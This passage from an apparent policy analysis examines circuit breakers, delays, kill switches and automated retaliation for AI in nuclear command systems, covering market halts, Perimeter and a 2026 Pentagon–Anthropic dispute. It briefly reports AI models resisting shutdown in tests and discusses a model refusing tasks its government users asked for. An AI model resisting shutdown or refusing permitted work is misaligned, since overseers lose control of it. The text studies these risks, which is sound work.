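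The objection is stronger for states whose weapons are few and easy to find, so a North Korean or Pakistani planner could reasonably refuse a pause that an American planner should accept.

Critics also predict that in a crisis, each side would race to restore its weapons to readiness before the other, and that the side that was ahead might be tempted to strike. Chambers and colleagues think this would bring nuclear forces into a crisis earlier, when misjudgement is most likely. They add that crews who no longer trained for daily alert would lose proficiency and make more mistakes when they returned to alert.

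The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of a study by Hans Kristensen and Matthew McKinzie, calls the race to raise readiness in a crisis a "straw man" because existing plans already include it, so the danger would not be new. They are right that the race exists today. American submarines would put to sea and bombers would load weapons, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days. Since the last treaty limiting the two arsenals expired in February 2026, each country could also add hundreds of stored warheads to its missiles.

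But present plans do not show that adding more weapons to a re-alerting race would be harmless. Sending submarines to sea makes waiting safer because it protects their weapons from attack, while putting warheads back on silo missiles restores the ability to fire first without making those missiles any harder to hit. A de-alerting plan that left submarines on patrol untouched would therefore be far less risky than one that took every weapon off alert at once.

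War on the Rocks' *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* dismissed the 2015 commission's plan as a stepping stone to total disarmament. That suspicion may explain why officials distrust the plan, but it does not show that the plan would fail. Ford, who shared some of the suspicion, objected more usefully to the precedent that supporters often cite. In 1991 Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off alert, but these were mostly weapons they no longer wanted, and they kept others ready to fire. Nobody has tested de-alerting on a force that a government still depends on.

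The two sides also interpret the false alarms differently. Chambers and colleagues are reassured that officers identified every past false warning before a president had to decide whether to launch. Ford cites what the political scientist Scott Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls", meaning that the same record can be evidence that the safeguards work or the result of luck so far. The Institute for Defense Analyses drew on 33 interviews with current and former officials and others close to nuclear policy, who know the procedures well but may be inclined to trust them.

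Ford proposed to get past the stalemate by reducing the reasons for launching early instead of the ability to do so. He recommended missile defences and command networks that could survive an attack. Chambers and colleagues, who oppose de-alerting, also list survivable forces and communications among their main recommendations, and Blair wanted them too, for his own reasons. This agreement matters more to a circuit breaker than the dispute over alert levels, because survivable forces reduce the harm a false trip could do.

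A breaker also avoids some of the objections to de-alerting. It briefly interrupts the flow of information and does not alter the missiles, so crews keep training and nothing has to be reassembled in a crisis. Like de-alerting, it creates a delay that an enemy might exploit, but this would be of little concern to a government that had already ruled out launching before enemy warheads land.

### What happened when markets paused

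Stock markets have used automatic pauses. The 2010 flash crash began with a large sale of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Trading algorithms rapidly traded the contracts with one another as prices fell. American regulators later found that a safeguard at the futures exchange had stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover.

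The five-second pause was long enough to break a loop between machines and let buyers return. A similarly brief pause might help when two military AI systems are reacting to each other, but it would be too short to help an officer decide whether a missile track is real.

The crash continued in individual shares after the futures had steadied, and the rules that followed covered trading in those shares. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these pauses with moving price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. They also lowered the first market-wide trigger from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent. The market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and a review by the exchanges and other market participants concluded that the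 halts had calmed trading without doing harm.

The narrower breakers worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the halts affected funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of its shares were not trading. NC3 similarly depends on combining inputs, so if a breaker cuts off one sensor's assessment, other software may keep combining the rest without accounting for the missing one.

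China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a leading index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The index hit both limits on the breaker's first day, 4 January. On 7 January it hit the first limit within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the second limit could stop them, and the market closed about two minutes later. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

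Economists call this rush the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders who fear a halt may place their orders sooner, which makes the halt more likely. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues modelled a market-wide breaker and found that volatility and the chance of reaching the limit both rose as prices approached it.

The evidence from real trading is mixed. David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that Taiwanese share prices accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but with only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction rather than a long closure. The Chinese case is hard to interpret because share prices were already falling for other reasons. How far apart the limits are and what happens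 after a halt seem to matter at least as much as the halt itself.

The analogy with a nuclear crisis holds where people can see a restriction coming and would lose something by being caught in it. A commander who knows that one more failed check will withhold the launch options might press the President to decide first, in which case the breaker would cause the haste it was meant to prevent. A rival could feel similar pressure if it believed the other side was about to restore its weapons to readiness. Designers could reduce the temptation by not displaying a countdown to the breaker tripping and by avoiding China's arrangement of a second, harsher limit close behind the first.

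A nuclear circuit breaker would pause only one side, and the comparison with stock exchanges fails in other ways too. Thousands of investors can rush to trade before an exchange's breaker trips, but in the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, and the president may not know how close the breaker is to tripping. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades after the 2010 crash, whereas a government cannot undo a missile strike.

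### Does faster analysis give leaders more time?

In March 2025 testimony quoted by Shanahan, General Cotton said Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with people keeping authority. Whether this gives a president more time to think depends on which steps AI speeds up and how everyone uses the time saved.

In Blair's timetable, staff take six minutes, from minute 4 to minute 10, to reach the President, connect advisers and give the briefing. If better software cut this to two minutes and the deadline for a decision stayed at minute 17, the President would have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. But the radars, the second kind of sensor, would still not detect the missiles until between minutes 10 and 15, because that depends on where the missiles are. The four extra minutes would therefore all come before any radar report.

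The President could use those minutes to call advisers or the other side's leader. But if an earlier briefing led people to expect an earlier decision, the President might order a launch on satellite data alone. A simple rule could prevent this by letting staff brief the President as soon as they liked but barring them from presenting launch options until the radars had had time to detect any missiles.

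Time saved after the decision would be more valuable. If the order reached the crews two minutes faster, the President could decide two minutes later, with radar data available, and still launch at the same time. But designers have the best reason to exclude AI from this part of the sequence, because it handles codes and launch orders. Simpler improvements to communications might save the same two minutes without the risk of using AI there.

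Chambers and colleagues expected faster processing of missile tracks to add little decision time. They judged that better warning before a launch and better assessment after an attack could add more than costly improvements to the sensors that detect missiles in flight. Preparation would also help, because many of the senior advisers who would join a conference have had little practice in nuclear decisions. A briefing wastes time if they have to learn the vocabulary while missiles are in the air.

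A rival's reaction could cancel any time gained by using AI. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is integrating AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. If Russian planners believed that Washington could assess an attack and respond in ten minutes, they might speed up their own procedures or look for ways to disable the American network first. Neither government would then have more time to decide, despite its faster tools. Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to reduce the time for human judgement in this way, and urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

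No public evidence shows whether faster AI analysis in NC3 does more to give leaders time to deliberate or to make them decide sooner. A government could test this in exercises by running the same warning with and without the AI tool, and recording when the leader decides and whether radar data had arrived by then. If leaders using the tool simply decided sooner, faster analysis would have shortened their deliberation.

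## Kill switches before and after launch

A delay gives people time to discover a mistake, but they then need a way to stop what the mistake started. A kill switch might shut down an AI component, block a launch, or destroy or disarm a missile in flight. Staff can turn off any computer they control, and American missile crews can already block some launches. But the United States has never put remote destruct devices on its deployed nuclear missiles.

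| Device | Who would hold it | Signal it needs | What it leaves behind | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shutdown | The duty commander | A hand-operated switch for power or network | Sensor data without the AI's interpretation | Other programs keep using old output, or staff cannot manage without it |
| Launch block | Launch crews, or the President for an order already given | An inhibit command or an authenticated cancellation | Missiles in their silos, ready for a new order | The message comes too late, the line is down, or an enemy forges a cancellation |
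| In-flight destruct | Whoever may order a launch | A secret code, usually relayed by satellite | Wreckage or a disarmed warhead, and a rival who saw the launch | The signal is lost, an enemy has the code, or the rival retaliates first |

### Turning off an AI system

The switch can be as simple as a key that a duty commander turns to cut power to the AI's computers or disconnect them from the network. It should work through hardware that the software cannot reach, since a program that has crashed or that an enemy controls may fail to carry out a stop command. Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in tests.

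Protecting the systems that use the AI's output is harder. Suppose data-fusion software supplies missile tracks to the officers' display, to a program that points the radars, and to a planning tool. After a shutdown, the display may freeze, leaving officers with tracks that are minutes old. The radars may search the wrong part of the sky. The planning tool may treat a lack of new tracks as a lack of missiles. The command centre could be left with almost no usable tracking data, even though every sensor was still working.

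FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had a similar failure on 14 August 2003. Its alarm software stalled without warning, and operators took the silence to mean the grid was normal. When the main server failed, a backup took over the stalled software and failed too, 13 minutes later. The operators missed the early signs of a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people.

An AI system in NC3 needs a replacement that is already running when staff turn the AI off. A simpler tracking program could continuously receive the same sensor data and keep its own list of tracks. If staff started it only after the shutdown, they would lose minutes while it loaded and built up tracks from new readings. As with a breaker trip, every program that uses the AI's output would also need a message that the interruption was deliberate. Commanders could turn the AI off for a whole shift in quiet periods to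 look for dependencies they had missed.

### A switch in a supplier's hands

A company that supplies AI to the military may be able to affect whether that AI works. This problem reached the American courts in 2026, in a dispute over military AI in general rather than NC3. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under contracts that barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk.

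A federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The relevant law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this did not require a bad motive, because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why". After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, the Pentagon had also worried that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding.

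Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denied that the company had any "back door or remote kill switch". Once Claude is running in a classified system, the company said, it cannot see how the military uses the model, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and the government can test it before using it. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. The company replied that its engineers would have access only if the Pentagon granted it, and would work under supervision. It also argued that a company planning sabotage would have accepted the contract without objecting.

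The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in this law meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, so the word would not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

A month earlier, a California court had reached a different result on a separate supply-chain designation under a narrower law. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, and wrote that "None of that is consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law.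 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026) thought it likely that the court would agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

The company's denial and the majority's answer largely concern different kinds of control. Anthropic was describing a copy of Claude already in use, while the "amber" remark was about the versions that would replace it. A supplier that withholds or changes the next version has a kill switch that takes effect over months. A government can protect itself by keeping the model on its own computers, securing the right to continue using a version it has tested, and having a second supplier.

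A restriction built into a model acts much faster, and nobody has to decide to use it. If a model in a warning centre declined a task because of its training, it would be something like a circuit breaker tripping under conditions that the staff's own government had never specified. Some restrictions could be useful, such as a refusal to select nuclear targets. But the government would need to know about them in advance, so it would have to test every new version on the tasks it would perform in a crisis.

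The dispute also gives a rough idea of how hard it can be to remove an AI system. Hegseth allowed Claude to stay in military use for up to six months after calling it a risk. Anthropic cited this as evidence that there was no emergency. Another possible explanation is that the military had come to depend on Claude, although the six months also allowed time to change contracts across the department. A commander who may have to shut down an AI system in a minute should prepare for its removal beforehand.

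### Blocking a launch

In a Minuteman squadron, two launch centres normally have to send a launch command, and crews at the other centres can cancel a command that comes from only one. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force requires many redundant software safeguards, which make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

Blair wrote that the command system was "designed to speedily enable, not block" nuclear use that a president has ordered. This and the account of the software safeguards can both be true, because the safeguards stop commands that nobody authorised, while Blair was describing a valid order. The Pentagon sends a valid order to the launch crews and to Strategic Command's headquarters at the same time. In Blair's timetable, the order has gone out by minute 20 and silo missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27. A general at headquarters who thought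 the order was a mistake would therefore have two to seven minutes to persuade the President to withdraw it.

A cancellation would have to reach every crew in that time. Crews should authenticate it as strictly as a launch order, since an enemy could otherwise forge one to keep the missiles in the ground during a real attack. Staff could save time by preparing the cancellation alongside the launch order, so they only have to release it. Even then, a president who reversed the decision at minute 22 might stop the later missiles but not the first ones.

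A physical block is more secure but slower to reverse. In 1991 American maintenance crews took Minuteman II missiles off alert with a safety switch inside each silo. No message from a launch centre could override the switch, so somebody had to return to the silo to put the missile back on alert. A physical block like this suits a standing policy or a long crisis better than a few minutes of doubt about an AI system.

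A block that depends on a signal can also fail if the equipment fails. In October 2010 a fault cut crews in Wyoming off from 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour. The crews could not have launched the missiles from their own centres, or detected and cancelled a launch command sent from elsewhere. Engineers could instead design each missile to fire only if it is receiving a continuous "permitted" signal. The missiles would then stay blocked if the line carrying the signal failed, but an enemy could disable them by cutting that line.

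### Destroying a missile in flight

On test flights, a safety officer can destroy a missile by radio if it veers off course. Officers used the same kind of system to destroy the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the explosion in 1986. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposed a version for deployed nuclear missiles, for use after an accidental or unauthorised launch.

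Frankel, a physicist, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had already promised something similar. Their 1971 accidents agreement requires a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in such an incident to make every effort to destroy it or render it harmless. Frankel found no sign that American officials had ever studied how to do this to a missile in flight.

The proposed system would work in five steps:

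1. Satellites, radars or sensors beside the silos detect the launch.
2. They report it to a control centre.
3. Someone with the authority to order a launch decides whether to abort this one.
4. The centre sends a destruct code to the missile through satellites.
5. It tells the target country where the missile is, so that the country can watch the destruction.

Different people would handle launching a weapon and destroying it at any level of command that lacks the authority to decide on a launch. The radio equipment would be ordinary. Frankel calculated that a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, would need no more than 12 watts to transmit to a receiver on the warhead's re-entry vehicle.

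Proving to the target country that a missile has been disabled is harder than sending the signal to disable it. Disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the target country would still see it coming and could not tell it was harmless. Radar could detect conventional charges exploding, but an attacker might fake the explosion and leave the warhead intact. Frankel's most convincing option was a very small nuclear explosion in space, whose X-rays other satellites could detect, but in a real crisis that might frighten the people it was meant to reassure. Cruise missiles are easier to deal with because they take hours to arrive and could turn towards empty ocean.

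The idea has come back several times since. A 2003 RAND study included destruct devices among ten options for reducing nuclear risks between the United States and Russia. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, argued for adding an abort link to Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, propose a one-way link that would let the missile receive a message but not send one. Controllers could reach an intercontinental missile during about five minutes of powered flight and the 20 to 25 minutes that follow. When the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot gas blocks radio signals until perhaps the last few seconds.

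### Keeping the code from an enemy

Strategic Air Command, which once controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles because the Soviet Union might find a way to trigger all the devices. Allen and Levin quote one of its commanders, Thomas Power, who feared that knowledgeable agents could "dud" the weapons. An enemy with the codes could attack first and then destroy the retaliating missiles in flight.

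An enemy would have almost no chance of guessing a code. Frankel's code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros, so it has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. The missile would accept codes only briefly and allow a limited number of attempts. With 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of destroying a particular missile. With 100 attempts at each of 400 missiles, the chance of destroying at least one would be about 1 in 107,000.

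Theft is a more realistic danger, and Frankel suggests several defences. Each missile could regularly generate a new code and send it to the control centre encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that both ends hold and use only once. Unlike most encryption, a one-time pad does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so it stays secure as long as the key is random and secret. Commanders could also split each code between several sites, so that a spy at one site would learn too little to use it.

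Frankel's last defence is a "disable code", which permanently turns off the destruct receiver. The command centre would send it after a deliberate launch, making any stolen destruct code useless. Frankel makes an exception for missiles launched on warning, because they may need to be destroyed if the warning proves false. A launch caused by faulty AI would fall under this exception. The receivers would therefore stay on when a circuit breaker's designers would most want them, but if the attack were real, the enemy could use stolen codes while they were on.

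None of these measures helps if someone has tampered with the receiver's electronics, and Allen and Levin assume that no one has. A single hidden flaw might affect every missile. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk", and no engineer could honestly say so. A government could limit the damage by fitting destruct devices only to silo missiles. In the United States, this would expose a little under a quarter of deployed warheads to this risk and leave the submarine force unaffected.

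Reliability and cost were further objections. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were extremely uncomfortable with destruct devices, mainly because extra parts could make a missile less reliable. They disliked coded locks even more, because a lock could stop them from firing at all. The reliability risk seems small if failures are independent. If the device wrongly destroyed one missile in 1,000, a force of 400 would lose less than half a missile on average. The cost of destruct devices would come mainly from satellites and from modifying every re-entry vehicle, and Frankel acknowledged that locks would be much cheaper.

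### If leaders think they can undo a launch

Frankel argued that a destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to assess a warning, because they could launch first and abort later. This would make launch on warning more believable as a deterrent. Frankel also mentioned the risk that it might encourage a president to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but considered this unrealistic.

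The danger looks more serious under the earlier rule for holding fire, P < Lf / (Lf + Lh). The country with vulnerable silos put both losses at 100, so its threshold was 50 per cent. If its leaders believe they can abort nine out of ten mistaken launches, Lf, the loss from a false launch, falls to 10 and the threshold drops to about 9 per cent. Two independent alarms, which give a 49.5 per cent probability of attack, would now justify launching. The chance that the warning was false and the abort failed would be about 5 per cent. Without the destruct system, the leaders would have waited and run no risk of starting a war by mistake.

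The rival may not wait 20 minutes either. Its satellites could detect the launch within about a minute, and if its procedures resembled the American ones, its leader might order retaliation by minute 17. The launching country would have to destroy its missiles, notify the rival and prove they were destroyed before then. Even if a destruct device worked 99 per cent of the time, about four missiles from a mistaken launch of 400 would still get through. Post-launch destruction therefore makes most sense for a single missile fired by accident, and much less for a full salvo that a president ordered because of a false warning.

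### What rivals know and what leaders can override

A kill switch that an enemy can trigger makes an attack more tempting, and governments have good reason to expect enemies to look for one. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) describes American officials considering cyberattacks that would disable enemy missiles before launch. Destruct receivers on those missiles would give the attackers an obvious target. An enemy might strike even if its stolen codes were out of date, as long as it believed they worked. A country that suspected its codes had been stolen might also want to fire early in a crisis, while it could still trust its missiles. The AI shutdown switch carries less of this risk if it is a physical key inside a guarded command post, although an enemy could still provoke false trips in the hope that officers would turn the key.

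Secrecy protects a kill switch but makes it less useful. A hidden destruct device might save a city from an accidental launch, but a rival who did not know about it would have no reason to hold back while the missile was in the air. A government could publish the general design and demonstrate it on test missiles while keeping the codes secret. Good cryptography is already designed to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. Frankel went further and suggested that Washington and Moscow launch shared relay satellites, with each country's secret equipment in its own package.

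Torges describes resistance from above to such checks, so leaders will probably insist on being able to override any switch. An override does little to weaken an AI shutdown, because a president who orders the system back on at least knows that officers distrusted it. It weakens a launch block more, because a president who still believed a false warning could lift the block. If the President also controlled the in-flight switch, he or she could use it to correct a mistake recognised in time, but it would not restrain a president who did not recognise the mistake. Giving the switch to someone else would let that person call off a nuclear strike the President had ordered. An enemy planning an attack would then have a strong reason to impersonate or coerce that person.

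## Automatic retaliation as the opposite design

Circuit breakers, delays and kill switches are fail-safe designs, because they default to inaction when something goes wrong. A fail-deadly design defaults to retaliation. A dead man's switch can work either way. On a tram, it applies the brakes if the driver collapses. According to *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024), early B-52 bombers had a fail-deadly switch that would detonate the bombs if enemy defences disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

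Fail-deadly design is meant to deter an enemy who hopes to escape retaliation by killing a country's leaders or cutting their communications. A pause gives that enemy more time to succeed, while retaliation that needs no living leader removes the reason to try. Automatic retaliation may also make the threat easier to believe, because a machine would carry it out even when a leader whose country is already in ruins might see no point in killing millions more people.

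### How Perimeter worked

The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) and from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book he edited. The evidence is thin. A note to the chapter says there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and Podvig relies partly on memoirs and interviews.

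In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the links that would carry the order. Because this command did not itself launch anything, leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to order retaliation on its own if sensors recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the post established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.

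Perimeter's role was to deliver the launch order. Its command rockets would fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

Accounts differ most on how much choice the people at the reserve post had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in a deep bunker whose job was to launch the command rockets. Podvig writes that outsiders do not know how much freedom such officers had to decide. The designers also planned a fully automatic version that, once activated, would have fired the rockets unless it received an order to stop within a certain time. According to the 2001 chapter, the Soviet Union rejected this plan partly because nobody might have been able to stop the process. Soviet documents from the 1980s also discuss switching on an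 automatic mode in a "threatening period" and telling the enemy about it. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes disagreement about whether Perimeter was ever fully deployed. Some form of it may still exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists three Sirena-M missiles, deployed in 2022, that carry a "command and control module" and no warheads. Russia seems to have kept its command rockets, but the listing does not show which people or systems can fire them.

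### Did it let leaders wait?

Perimeter may have made a false alarm less dangerous. A Soviet leader who expected to die in an attack had a reason to launch on warning. With a reserve post standing by, he could instead send the preliminary command and wait, because the post could retaliate even if he was killed. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the post would have no grounds to act. This would have been the case in 1983 if Petrov's superiors had believed the false alarm and followed this procedure.

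Podvig agrees that the Soviet system let leaders wait for proof of an attack before deciding, but Perimeter was only part of the reason. Soviet planners also expected enough weapons to survive. In one document, the assumption was that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

The sources conflict on how far Moscow relied on waiting. The 2001 chapter includes launch on warning in the main Soviet option, but Podvig writes in a later paper that planners considered and rejected it in the late 1960s. From the early 1980s they prepared to fire during an attack, but only after the first explosions. Russia's current doctrine leaves more room for an early launch. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, quote its first condition for nuclear use, "reliable data on the launch of ballistic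 missiles" aimed at Russia or its allies. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. Even so, having a backup for retaliation has not led Moscow to give up the option of launching early.

Waiting this way is also risky because, once leaders have sent the preliminary command, a single accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion and a broken communications link could look like the start of a war. The officers at the reserve post would then be the last safeguard, which is a strong argument against replacing them with software.

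### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther, a deterrence specialist, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, proposed an American equivalent in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation, particularly hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, was rapidly reducing the time available to detect a launch, decide on a response and direct the forces. They called for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

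In the more detailed 2024 version, a newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and show the president the stored choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find the closest stored choice and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy so. Algorithms of different designs would check the same data, and people would step in if the results differed.

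Lowther and McGiffin compare their system to Perimeter, but it would act on different evidence.

| | Perimeter, according to Podvig | Automatic mode, according to Lowther and McGiffin | NC3 circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, after a preliminary command | Detection of incoming weapons, after the president switches it on | Evidence that AI output is faulty or manipulated |
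| Who decides what happens next | Someone in the surviving chain of command | Software, using the president's stored choice | People, using other evidence |
| Likely result of a convincing false warning | No launch, because there are no explosions | A launch, unless another check catches the error | A pause, if the breaker detects the fault |

The argument that Perimeter let leaders wait therefore does not support the American proposal. Automatic mode would launch on warning and remove the president's last chance to doubt that warning.

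Requiring the algorithms to agree offers limited protection, because separately built models often make the same mistakes. The separate infrared and radar checks that Lowther and McGiffin would keep are a stronger safeguard. If the algorithms disagreed, people would have to take over with even less time than they have now.

Early critics focused on the danger of an accident. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, criticized the idea harshly, mainly because removing people could lead to an accidental launch and an unintended war, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener were less dismissive, and in War on the Rocks they asked for a more reasoned and informed debate than "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets". According to AI Frontiers,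 the idea is politically hopeless because any suggestion of putting AI in charge would cause a public outcry.

One part of the proposal worth keeping is having presidents work through scenarios in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision without having practised it. This practice would help even without software that can authorise a launch. The choices a president stores in advance could include waiting for radar confirmation.

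### Testing whether automation makes threats more credible

Perimeter was meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied a more aggressive use, in which a state automates a nuclear threat to make others back down. They draw on the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system might similarly make a nuclear threat credible even if a sane leader would be unlikely to choose to carry it out.

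The experiments described a fictional crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically once Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

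Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one sample of members of parliament (MPs). The second public sample and the MPs read a milder version that omitted the statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
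|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat that Putin controlled. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defying Russia. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or people's views on military spending and nuclear disarmament.

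It is unclear why automation made the MPs less willing to defy a threat that they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz's August 2026 account, distinguishes Perimeter's defensive purpose from this coercive one. It summarises the results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but only the first public sample clearly showed both effects. The MPs, whose views are closest to those of decision-makers, showed only a greater willingness to back down.

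Automation made the threat more credible to the public, but not to MPs. The public also thought automation more dangerous, but this does not necessarily weaken the threat, because people may back down for fear of an accident. Engineers would have to determine whether automation actually makes accidents more likely, since a survey cannot. The record of false alarms suggests that it would if the system acted on warning data alone.

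The surveys are also a weak guide to what a prime minister would do. Respondents had no advisers or classified intelligence, and nobody would die because of their answers. In a real crisis, leaders might doubt that the system was switched on. The experiments measured only how the targets of a threat react, not whether any leader would give up control to make one. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves warn states against adopting such systems.

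### Would a pause make a threat less believable?

None of the experiments included a country whose forces pause, so they cannot measure how much a breaker would reduce the credibility of a country's threats. The effect probably depends on the threat. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is believable if the weapons and someone to order their use will survive, and a ten-minute pause changes neither. A threat to launch silo missiles before they are hit depends on speed, so a pause that the adversary knows about would weaken it. A threat to use nuclear weapons first might also become somewhat less believable, because a pause gives leaders one more chance to change their minds. This could matter to the United States, which has not ruled out first use in defence of its allies.

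If a state has a survivable second-strike force, a circuit breaker would therefore do little to weaken retaliation, but it might still weaken threats of first use. Such a force may also make automation less appealing. Horowitz argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways, though he acknowledges there is little evidence yet about how militaries will use AI.

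Even with hidden submarines, a country with a breaker would still need reserve command posts whose staff could act lawfully if an attack killed the leadership during a pause. Such posts are compatible with a breaker, which checks for bad data, because their staff would wait for explosions before acting. But if tripping the breaker cut the line that carries the leaders' orders, staff at a reserve post might take the silence as a sign that the leaders were dead. The breaker should therefore interrupt only the AI's output and leave the command links open.

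### When only one side pauses

Suppose two rivals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching on a false warning, a combined risk of about 2 in 1,000. If one installs a breaker that stops 95 per cent of its own false-warning launches, the combined risk falls to about 1.05 in 1,000. If the other then adopts an automatic response that triples its risk, the combined risk rises to about 3.05 in 1,000, which is higher than at the start but lower than the roughly 4 in 1,000 it would be without the breaker. On these invented figures, a breaker is worth having whatever the rival does, as long as it does not encourage the rival to automate or attack.

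One country's circuit breaker could not stop a rival's automatic system from launching by mistake. The missiles would be real and the warning correct, so the breaker should let the warning through. Leaders with a survivable force could still wait to see how large the attack was and hear the rival's explanation before choosing a response. If both sides' systems retaliated automatically, the first mistaken launch could trigger full retaliation before anyone had explained the mistake.

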